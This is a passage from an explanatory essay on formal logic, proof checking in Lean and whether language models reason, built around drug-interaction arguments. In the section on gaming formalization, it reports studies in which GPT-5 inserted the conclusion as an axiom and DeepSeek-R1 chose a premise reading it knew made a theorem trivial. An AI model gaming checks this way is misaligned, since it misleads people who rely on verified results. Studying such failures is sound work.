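| 4 | $U(d)$ | Lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens |

For morphine, line 2 would be $U(m)$ and line 3 would be $B(m) \to U(m)$. No rule lets us derive $B(m)$ from these lines, because modus ponens only goes from the "if" part to the "then" part.

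In 1936, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave a standard for judging whether a calculus should have these rules or others, such as the backwards rule that would allow the morphine argument. He did this by defining consequence without mentioning rules. In the textbook version of his account, an interpretation consists of a non-empty collection of objects, an object for each name and a set of objects for each predicate. A conclusion $\varphi$ follows from a set of premises $\Gamma$, written $\Gamma \models \varphi$, if it is true under every interpretation that makes all the premises true.

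An interpretation with a single object, named $m$, is enough to refute the morphine argument. The object is in the set for $U$, and the set for $B$ is empty. The premise "Every $B$ is $U$" is true because there are no $B$s, and the premise $U(m)$ is also true, but the conclusion $B(m)$ is false. The same interpretation refutes the lorazepam argument because it uses no facts about lorazepam. The quick test from the introduction, swapping in another subject, is an informal way to look for such an interpretation.

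In Tarski's account, whether an argument is valid depends on which words keep a fixed meaning. "Lorazepam is a benzodiazepine, so it is a sedative" is invalid, though it seems to follow to a pharmacologist, because "benzodiazepine" and "sedative" can stand for any sets. It becomes valid once someone adds the premise that every benzodiazepine is a sedative. Tarski admitted that he knew no objective way to draw a sharp line between logical words and the rest. In practice, this is easy to remedy by writing down the extra premise, where other people can check it.

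The two definitions might have disagreed. Writing $\Gamma \vdash \varphi$ for "the calculus has a proof of $\varphi$ from $\Gamma$", the result for first-order logic is

$$\Gamma \vdash \varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Gamma \models \varphi$$

The left-to-right half is the soundness theorem, where soundness is a property of a whole calculus, not of one argument. To prove it, one shows that whenever a rule is applied to formulas that are true under an interpretation, the formula it produces is also true under that interpretation. One then applies this result to each line of a proof in order. The backwards rule fails this test on the one-object interpretation. The other half is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. If a first-order argument has no proof, some interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, so every valid first-order argument has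 a finite proof. None of the process-based definitions has a result like this.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A program can check a formal proof without any information about its subject, such as benzodiazepines. It checks whether each line is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. In a proof of $n$ lines, there are fewer than $n^2$ pairs of earlier lines to try for modus ponens at each line, so the check always finishes.

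Deciding whether a conclusion follows at all is much harder. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every first-order argument. Turing's proof turns any computer program into an argument whose premises describe the program's instructions and starting state, and whose conclusion states that the program eventually halts. The conclusion follows exactly when the program halts. A procedure for deciding what follows would therefore also decide which programs halt, and Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that.

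Completeness still guarantees that a program working through every possible proof in order of length will eventually find one if the conclusion follows. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may never end, and not having found a proof so far doesn't show whether one exists. Some restricted kinds of argument are easier to check. The drug arguments use only predicates that apply to one thing at a time, and with $k$ such predicates it is enough to check interpretations of up to $2^k$ objects, which is four for $B$ and $U$.

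The difference between finding and checking matters for language models because only the checker has to be reliable.

### How Lean rejects a bad step

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales knows the cost of doing this by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. It uses type theory instead of first-order logic. Every statement is a type, a proof of the statement is an object of that type, and checking a proof means checking types. Here are the diazepam and morphine arguments in Lean:

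```lean
variable (Drug : Type) (Benzo Unsafe : Drug → Prop)
variable (diazepam morphine : Drug)

example (h1 : ∀ x, Benzo x → Unsafe x) (h2 : Benzo diazepam) :
    Unsafe diazepam :=
  h1 diazepam h2

example (h1 : ∀ x, Benzo x → Unsafe x) (h2 : Unsafe morphine) :
    Benzo morphine :=
  h1 morphine h2      -- error
```

The premise `h1` works like a function that takes a drug and a proof that the drug is a benzodiazepine, and returns a proof that the drug is unsafe with alcohol. The first example supplies both, so Lean accepts it. In the last line of the second example, `h1` requires a proof that morphine is a benzodiazepine, but `h2` is a proof that morphine is unsafe with alcohol. Lean therefore reports a type mismatch, whereas in the English version the word "so" made the same step look valid.

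The error shows only that this proof fails. Showing that the argument is invalid requires a counterexample, such as the one-object interpretation, which Lean can also check.

Lean would accept the amoxicillin argument if "amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine" were among the premises. A writer who uses a statement without proving it or listing it as a premise has to declare it as an axiom, and Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on. Within Lean, then, anyone can tell whether a conclusion follows from the premises or a model made it up, and a fabricated premise has to be stated openly.

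### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

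Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It passed six checkers the next day.

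People could know that the conclusion follows without settling how Claude reasoned, or even having a readable explanation of the proof. Michael Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

People do have to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small component, the kernel, to check every proof, and that users should also run several other checkers in case one has a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a bug that let a false proof through in July, which the developers fixed an hour after it was reported. Lean has since gained a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it is correct. Claude wrote both under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De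 Moura, 2026). The proof is a soundness theorem for a working program. It establishes that everything con-leche accepts is true under some interpretation in set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false, but it still compiles. People would discover this mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because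 the proof would then succeed.

Long definitions make such slips harder to spot. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and just stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena also discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Some 290 of them came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement the year before in *Formalizing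 zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often language models make mistakes when translating mathematics into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and retry after error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini then judged these translations, and 131 passed. Human reviewers checked the 67 that failed and confirmed that 54 stated something different from the original.

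One of the 54 concerned the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib sets the "inverse" of such a matrix to zero by convention. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition in the translation without containing the identity, so the translation compiled but was false. Results like this arose partly because the agent learned from Lean's error messages how to write code that compiled, even if it didn't match what the textbook meant. Across the versions of the agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, access to these messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected.

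Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94% and 96% of the statements at the first attempt. A judge rejected 54 of their translations between them, but on a second look only 4 of the 54 contained real errors. (Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, so the overall error rates are unknown.)

### From English into logic

Textbook mathematics is already close to formal language. Everyday English is further away, and a sentence can have several correct translations. "Every patient took a sedative" could mean that each took some sedative or other, or that there was one sedative that they all took:

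$$\forall x\,(P(x) \to \exists y\,(S(y) \wedge T(x,y))) \qquad \exists y\,(S(y) \wedge \forall x\,(P(x) \to T(x,y)))$$

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, show that the choice of predicates causes problems even when the meaning is clear. "Every student passed some exam" can be formalized with a relation between students and exams, or with a single predicate for having passed some exam. Both are correct, but only the first can express which exam a student passed. Similarly, the predicate $U$ represents "unsafe with alcohol" as a single property, without separating out alcohol, so a calculus can't combine it with "wine contains alcohol" to conclude anything about wine.

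Clark and Katz tested three small open models, chosen because they are cheap to run. Between 66% and 74% of their translations matched the reference on three standard sets of logic puzzles, but only 23% did on a new set of long sentences designed to be difficult. Asking language models to check the translations didn't help much. The best checker on the long sentences approved 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of those with a deliberate mistake.

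Clark and Katz's alternative uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out a sentence's possible readings, and a logic solver to compare each reading with the model's formula. When they kept only the problems in which every translation passed, a separate program answered all of those problems correctly. But only 26% to 70% of the problems got an answer, depending on the puzzle set.

A wrong translation can also hide a hallucination inside a valid proof. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean and solve them. When a model translated and proved in a single step, they found no sign of systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. When the models had to finalize the translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added axioms during the proof in 107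 of 909 runs. In more than half of these, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages revealed the added axioms. DeepSeek-R1 instead made its mistakes during translation, where there was no earlier version to compare them with. In one problem, it wrote in its chain of thought that a certain reading of a premise would make the theorem trivial, then used that reading, and Lean accepted the proof.

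These failures are serious, but vagueness about validity doesn't explain them, because every one of these proofs met an exact definition of "follows from". The models failed to represent the premises correctly, and first-order logic has no rules for doing that.

### Tools for everyday text

Some tools attempt the translation anyway. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon, translates each step of a chain of thought into logic. A solver then tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a premise in the source document or in common sense that would make it follow. A step fails if the system can't translate it, if it contradicts earlier statements, or if the model finds no suitable premise.

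In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, and the question is whether he qualified for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. It then finds the document's rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. Feng and colleagues are wrong to add that the premise about ages would contradict "Charlie is at most 15". A bound of 18 doesn't imply a bound of 15, but the two are compatible. This kind of slip is easy to miss in plain English, but a solver given the formulas would catch it.

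They tested the method on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| US tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is informative for the puzzles. For the biomedical questions, it raises the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points, and three quarters of the chains don't pass. The search for missing premises can also introduce false ones. The morphine argument becomes valid if someone adds "everything unsafe with alcohol is a benzodiazepine", and a system looking for any premise that makes the argument valid might well propose it. Feng and colleagues use another language model to filter out bad premises, but they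 acknowledge they can't guarantee that the premises or the original text are correct.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a related product called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, such as an airline's rules on correcting the name on a ticket. As AWS describes it, the system translates the document into logical rules, which the customer can review and edit, and then checks a chatbot's answers against them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure for the best case, and it doesn't show how many wrong responses get through. AWS tells customers that the wording of the variable descriptions is the most important factor in accuracy, because a language model uses them to match ordinary sentences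 to the formal rules. The solver applies those rules exactly, but the product's accuracy is limited by how well the model does this matching.

Human review of the rules is an advantage over VeriCoT, since a company has to get its policy right only once. This approach suits questions that a written policy settles, but no such document covers a doctor's general knowledge of drugs.

### When the premises are uncertain

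Most everyday arguments don't aim at certainty, and probability is the strongest formal theory for these. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Bayes' rule determines how degrees of belief should change when evidence arrives, as in the case of the empty pill packet.

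Probability also makes precise the earlier remark that the lorazepam argument is passable as a hunch. Suppose that 5% of drugs are benzodiazepines, that all of these are unsafe with alcohol, and that 30% of other drugs are too. On learning only that a drug is unsafe with alcohol, one should raise the probability that it is a benzodiazepine to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.15$$

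It is right to infer that the drug is about three times as likely to be a benzodiazepine, but not that it is one. The same calculation applies to morphine for someone who knows nothing else about it.

Deduction keeps a role here. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the conclusion of a valid argument can't be more uncertain than its premises are in total:

$$1 - P(C) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(A_i)\big)$$

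If both premises about diazepam have a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9. With twenty such premises, that minimum is zero. A long argument can therefore be valid at every step, start from premises that are each very likely, and still give little reason to believe its conclusion.

Another approach keeps the rules of logic but lets new information cancel a conclusion. Classical consequence is monotonic, which means that adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. Ordinary inference isn't monotonic, so a nurse who is told that Ann took diazepam, a benzodiazepine, concludes that she will be drowsy, but withdraws this on learning that benzodiazepines make Ann agitated, as they do a few people. In default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980, the nurse's rule is to conclude that someone who took a benzodiazepine will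 be drowsy if nothing else known rules that out. These default rules can conflict. For example, if Ann also drank a lot of coffee, and coffee drinkers are normally alert, the theory permits either conclusion unless someone ranks the rules.

Default logic also lacks the main practical attraction of ordinary proofs, which is that each step is easy to check. To apply a default, one must know that its conclusion is consistent with everything else one believes. Church and Turing's result implies that no procedure can establish this in general, so checking a single step can be as hard as finding a whole proof.

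The probabilistic theory idealises the reasoner even more. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a person who is certain of the axioms of mathematics must be certain of every theorem. By this standard, anyone sure of the axioms in 1859 should already have been sure of the Riemann hypothesis and could have learned nothing from Alpöge's proof, but real mathematicians learned a great deal from it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but it is far too slow to use.

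Even a reasoner who knew every consequence of its beliefs would need more than logic to decide what to believe. Suppose a doctor believes that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine and works out that this implies it is unsafe with alcohol. She could accept the conclusion or give up the premise. Both responses are consistent with the argument's validity, which is one reason the philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that logic is a theory of reasoning.

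## The view that no set of formal rules can define reasoning

Harman defended this view in *Change in View* (1986) by distinguishing reasoning from argument. An argument is a set of statements, and the rules of logic determine which statements follow from which, whereas reasoning is something a person does over time to revise their beliefs.

Contradictions make the difference obvious. Suppose the doctor who thinks that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine also believes that every benzodiazepine is a sedative. It follows that amoxicillin is a sedative, but she has prescribed it for years and knows that it isn't. In classical logic, contradictory beliefs imply every statement. From "amoxicillin is a sedative" she can derive "amoxicillin is a sedative or the hospital is on fire". From that and "amoxicillin is not a sedative" she can derive "the hospital is on fire". Both steps are valid, but she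 shouldn't conclude that there is a fire. She should stop believing that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine. The rules of deduction only add lines to a proof, and none of them requires her to drop a premise. Nor do they determine which belief to drop, since giving up any one of the three would remove the contradiction.

Formal theories of giving up beliefs do exist, and Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best known in 1985. A standard way of applying it is to rank a person's beliefs by how firmly they hold them and drop the least firmly held first. But the theory doesn't supply the ranking, so it doesn't explain why the doctor is right to trust years of prescribing over a half-remembered classification. Harman's argument therefore works against equating reasoning with deduction, but it doesn't rule out a formal theory of belief change that takes some of its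 judgements from outside.

A chatbot has the same problem when a user writes that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine and asks whether it is safe with wine. An answer that rejects the user's premise is better than one that follows from it.

### Carroll's regress

Even where deduction is the right tool, a list of statements and rules leaves something out. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 in a short comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction of the same title, but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

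Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that as well, and the Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it in his notebook as C. Achilles now says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is a further claim, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", which he is also happy to accept once Achilles has written it down. In general, each new premise has the form

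$$C_1 = (A \wedge B) \to Z, \qquad C_{n+1} = (A \wedge B \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \to Z$$

When the narrator returns months later, the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more. He has accepted every statement Achilles offered him except Z. The philosopher Peter Winch concluded from the story in 1958 that learning to infer means learning to do something, as well as learning how propositions are related.

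Proof calculi accommodate this point by having rules as well as axioms. Modus ponens is a rule that permits writing a new line, and it doesn't appear as a formula on any line. Without rules, nobody could prove anything except the axioms and premises.

The Tortoise's regress doesn't show that machines can't infer. When Lean checks a proof, its kernel applies the rule without needing a further statement that permits it. The regress does apply to prompts, since adding "apply modus ponens carefully" to a language model's prompt is like adding a line to Achilles' notebook. The added text may well help, because it changes the model's probabilities, but the model still has to follow the instruction correctly.

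### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) asks what a thinker has to do, beyond accepting statements, to count as inferring. His example is someone who recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet.

Premises can cause a conclusion without the thinker inferring it. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought that he is having fun regularly and directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. He hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, because he doesn't regard his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian concludes that inference must meet what he calls the taking condition: the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that.

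This condition allows for bad reasoning, since people can be wrong about what supports what. Someone who thinks that morphine must be a benzodiazepine because it is unsafe with alcohol has still made an inference, though a poor one. The condition also explains how deduction differs from induction in the thinker's mind. A mathematician should worry if someone points out that his inference isn't valid, because he took his premises to guarantee his conclusion, but a scientist needn't.

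It is much harder to explain what "taking" is. If taking is a belief that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and the thinker needs that belief as a premise, Carroll's regress starts again. If it is a belief about the thinker's own beliefs, it seems too sophisticated for a child playing hide-and-seek, who can still work out that nobody would hide behind a tree and leave a bicycle leaning against it. Boghossian rejects the suggestion that taking is just being ready to cite the premises when asked, because what people say may be good evidence of their reasons but can't determine what those reasons are.

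He is most attracted to the idea that taking consists in following a rule, such as modus ponens. But to deliberately follow the rule "answer every email at once", a person has to understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it. Following a rule therefore requires inference, so it is circular to explain inference as rule-following.

Boghossian used to think such regresses were impossible to overcome. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) suggests a solution in which the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of a given form are true, the conclusion must be too. These takings can then guide thought without further inference. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't deduce each stroke from that intention.

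The tennis example is a good reply to the regress, but an engineer could build a robot that also hits a backhand whenever the ball comes to its left. Boghossian excludes machines for a different reason. People hold a machine's designers or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine. He acknowledges that he is stipulating a notion of inference that includes responsibility, so the exclusion doesn't show that a machine couldn't keep track of what follows from what. Philip Pettit, whom he quotes in the earlier paper, gives a reason that is easier to test. Pettit's robots can't reason because they can't ask whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide them. Reasoning models routinely write out such questions, so the test for them is whether the question affects what comes next.

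### Broome on following a rule

John Broome tries to avoid the circularity by explaining rule-following without appealing to inference. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he defines reasoning as operating on the contents of one's attitudes by following a rule, such as modus ponens, to arrive at the content of a new attitude.

In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) says that a person follows a rule when she acts on a disposition both to act in a certain way and for that way of acting to seem right to her, relative to the rule. Seeming right involves being open to correction and isn't a feeling. If she checked the step and it no longer seemed right, she would change her mind. Someone who answers "54" to "nine sixes" can check by subtracting 6 from 60, whereas someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check.

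Broome can therefore distinguish between misapplying a rule and following an incorrect one. Either mistake could produce the morphine argument. Someone who tried to apply modus ponens but misread a premise would withdraw the conclusion after checking the reasoning. Someone whose rule runs backwards, from "unsafe with alcohol" to "benzodiazepine", would check it and find no mistake. The distinction resembles Lawrence and Maasch's, in which a system can apply a bad rule with full process validity.

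This account is useful because checking is observable. If a model asked to check its steps withdrew the bad ones and kept the good ones, that would be some evidence that it was following a rule. If it withdrew good and bad steps equally often, it would only be responding to being questioned.

Systematic mistakes are harder for Broome to explain. He cautiously suggests that a step is right relative to a rule if it would generally seem right to the person if they checked it repeatedly. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19 and get 28 each time he checks, so by this standard 28 is the right answer for him.

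McHugh and Way, in *Broome on Reasoning*, object that Broome's definition doesn't explain why anyone should care about reasoning well. They think the point of reasoning is to get things right. They propose that correct reasoning leads from true beliefs to true beliefs, other things being equal, and that the reasoner must be in a position to be sensitive to this. Without the second condition, anyone could correctly infer a hard theorem from the axioms without a proof, as long as it followed. McHugh and Way distinguish between inferring a conclusion that follows and inferring it because it follows. A model that recites the diazepam argument from memory gives a conclusion that follows, but that isn't why the model gives it.

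### Kripke's problem about rules

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition:

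$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, she should have answered 5. The suggestion is crazy, but every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. A general instruction she once gave herself won't settle the question, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

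Kripke argues that her dispositions don't determine which function she meant either, although she was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. They therefore fit addition and also any function that differs from it only for those numbers. They also include her mistakes. The man who forgets to carry means addition and gets it wrong, but an account based on dispositions implies that he means some other function and gets it right. Finally, dispositions concern only what people will answer, while meaning addition seems to determine what they should answer.

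Simon Blackburn replies to the point about finiteness that an ordinary glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Perhaps a person can likewise be disposed to give the right sum for numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing at all, whereas a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't make her a potential world champion now. Kripke, on behalf of Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact that makes someone mean addition. On his solution, people say that someone means addition when her answers agree with the community's often enough.

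Lawrence and Maasch's definition needs an answer to Kripke, because a system can't apply a rule exactly unless something settles which rule it is applying. The choice of rules already determined whether a program that always answers "4" counted as reasoning. But Kripke's problem threatens the meaning of "plus" and "blue" just as much, and mathematicians define addition exactly without solving it. A definition of reasoning in terms of rules would be no worse off than the definition of addition.

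The practical version of the problem is easier than the one Kripke's sceptic raises. A network that had memorised every sum of numbers below 57 and guessed the rest would pass any test that used only small numbers, but a tester can make progress by asking for 68 + 57 or by examining how the network computes its answers.

### Inference without taking

Other philosophers think Boghossian's difficulties come from the taking condition itself. Wright (2012) recommends dropping it in a reply to Boghossian, and Siegel uses imagined cases to argue against it in *Inference without Reckoning*.

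In one of Siegel's examples, a customer waiting at the post office watches the clerk serve someone and concludes that the clerk is kind. She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling parcels, but she couldn't say so. In another, a man who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky. Without realising it, he is responding to the salt, the grease, some moral arguments against eating meat and the fact that someone he dislikes loves pepperoni. Both conclusions can have better or worse grounds, and the tastes of someone he dislikes are a poor ground for his. Siegel regards this dependence on grounds as what makes something an inference. She concludes that people often infer without being able to find out, by reflection, what they inferred from.

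Siegel doesn't count every sequence of thoughts as inference. Someone who thinks that sixteen people fit in the room, and then that it is sixteen days till the next full moon, may only be following the rhythm of the words. Someone whose every thought about salt leads to some thought about pepper is responding to the concept of salt, not to a claim about it. In inference, the thinker responds to information that could be true or false. Siegel contrasts this response with others but doesn't analyse it further, so her account can exclude some cases but doesn't supply a general test.

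Part of the disagreement is verbal, because Boghossian says he is concerned only with reasoning that people can become aware of. But the disagreement also affects what we can conclude from a bad explanation, since on Siegel's view someone who is wrong about her reasons may still have inferred her conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that the taking condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

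*Inferential transitions* offers a definition that a machine might meet. It defines basic inference as a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture. A richer kind also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the transition. It is unclear how this applies to language models. A transformer's architecture contains matrix multiplications but not modus ponens. Training might produce something in the network that works like modus ponens, but one would have to decide whether a learned rule counts as built in.

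### Reasons that did not move people

Experiments in psychology support Siegel's claim that people can be wrong about their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported several in 1977. In one, 52 people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

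In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students rarely mentioned the word pairs and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These explanations sounded like reasons, but the link between the ocean and Tide is the kind of association that Siegel distinguishes from inference.

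In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of each person's fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% on the most generous count. Many who didn't notice explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. So Boghossian was right that being ready to cite a reason doesn't make it one's reason.

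Split-brain patients have had surgery, usually for severe epilepsy, to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, hadn't seen the snow, but he explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

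Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that a shopper who compares stockings from left to right, and prefers the latest pair unless it is worse, will end up choosing the pair on the right. Position wasn't her reason, so her denial could be true. The split-brain result comes from very unusual patients. All these studies concern quick choices or associations, which may have involved little reasoning to report. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards.

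So a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a person or machine reached a conclusion for the reasons given. But people who make up reasons for their choice of stockings can still do long division. Likewise, making up an explanation afterwards doesn't alone show that a model never reasons.

### A clinical typology applied to a model

In 1987 Michael Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation in a study of patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. Spontaneous confabulation is confident and elaborate, while provoked confabulation consists of brief wrong answers that patients give when someone tests their memory. He thought the provoked kind might be a normal response to a weak memory, because healthy people made similar errors when they tried to recall a story after a long delay.

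*The Character of Confabulation*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, turns this typology into three measurements. One is how uncertain the model is about each token, as measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log_2 p(w)$$

Low entropy is a proxy for confident delivery. A model that gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The other two measures are how much the answer elaborates and how far the model's stated confidence differs from its actual confidence.

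The study applied these measurements to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3% | 17% |
| Refused | 69% | 0% |
| Confabulated | Not reported | 66% (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked) |

With reasoning on, the model got more questions right but stopped abstaining. Assuming it attempted every question it didn't refuse, its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from about 10% to 17%. A single accuracy score would hide this change in behaviour, though a result from such a small model is weak evidence about current ones. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 answers (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

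The typology classifies wrong answers by how they sound, so it doesn't identify their causes. A model could give an equally confident and elaborate answer by drawing a valid inference from a factual error, such as classing amoxicillin as a benzodiazepine, or by making up the whole argument. Kopelman's categories are about gaps in memory, so they suit invented facts better than bad inferences.

### Are propositions missing?

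*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical preprint, argues that language models invent facts because they represent the meanings of tokens but have no proper representation of propositions, the true or false claims that sentences state. Truth therefore can't constrain what the models write. The preprint calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that training data and prompts are unreliable. On this account, better data alone wouldn't be enough, because a model could recombine words from true sentences into a false one. For example, "morphine is an opioid" and "diazepam is a benzodiazepine" contain all the words needed for "morphine is a benzodiazepine".

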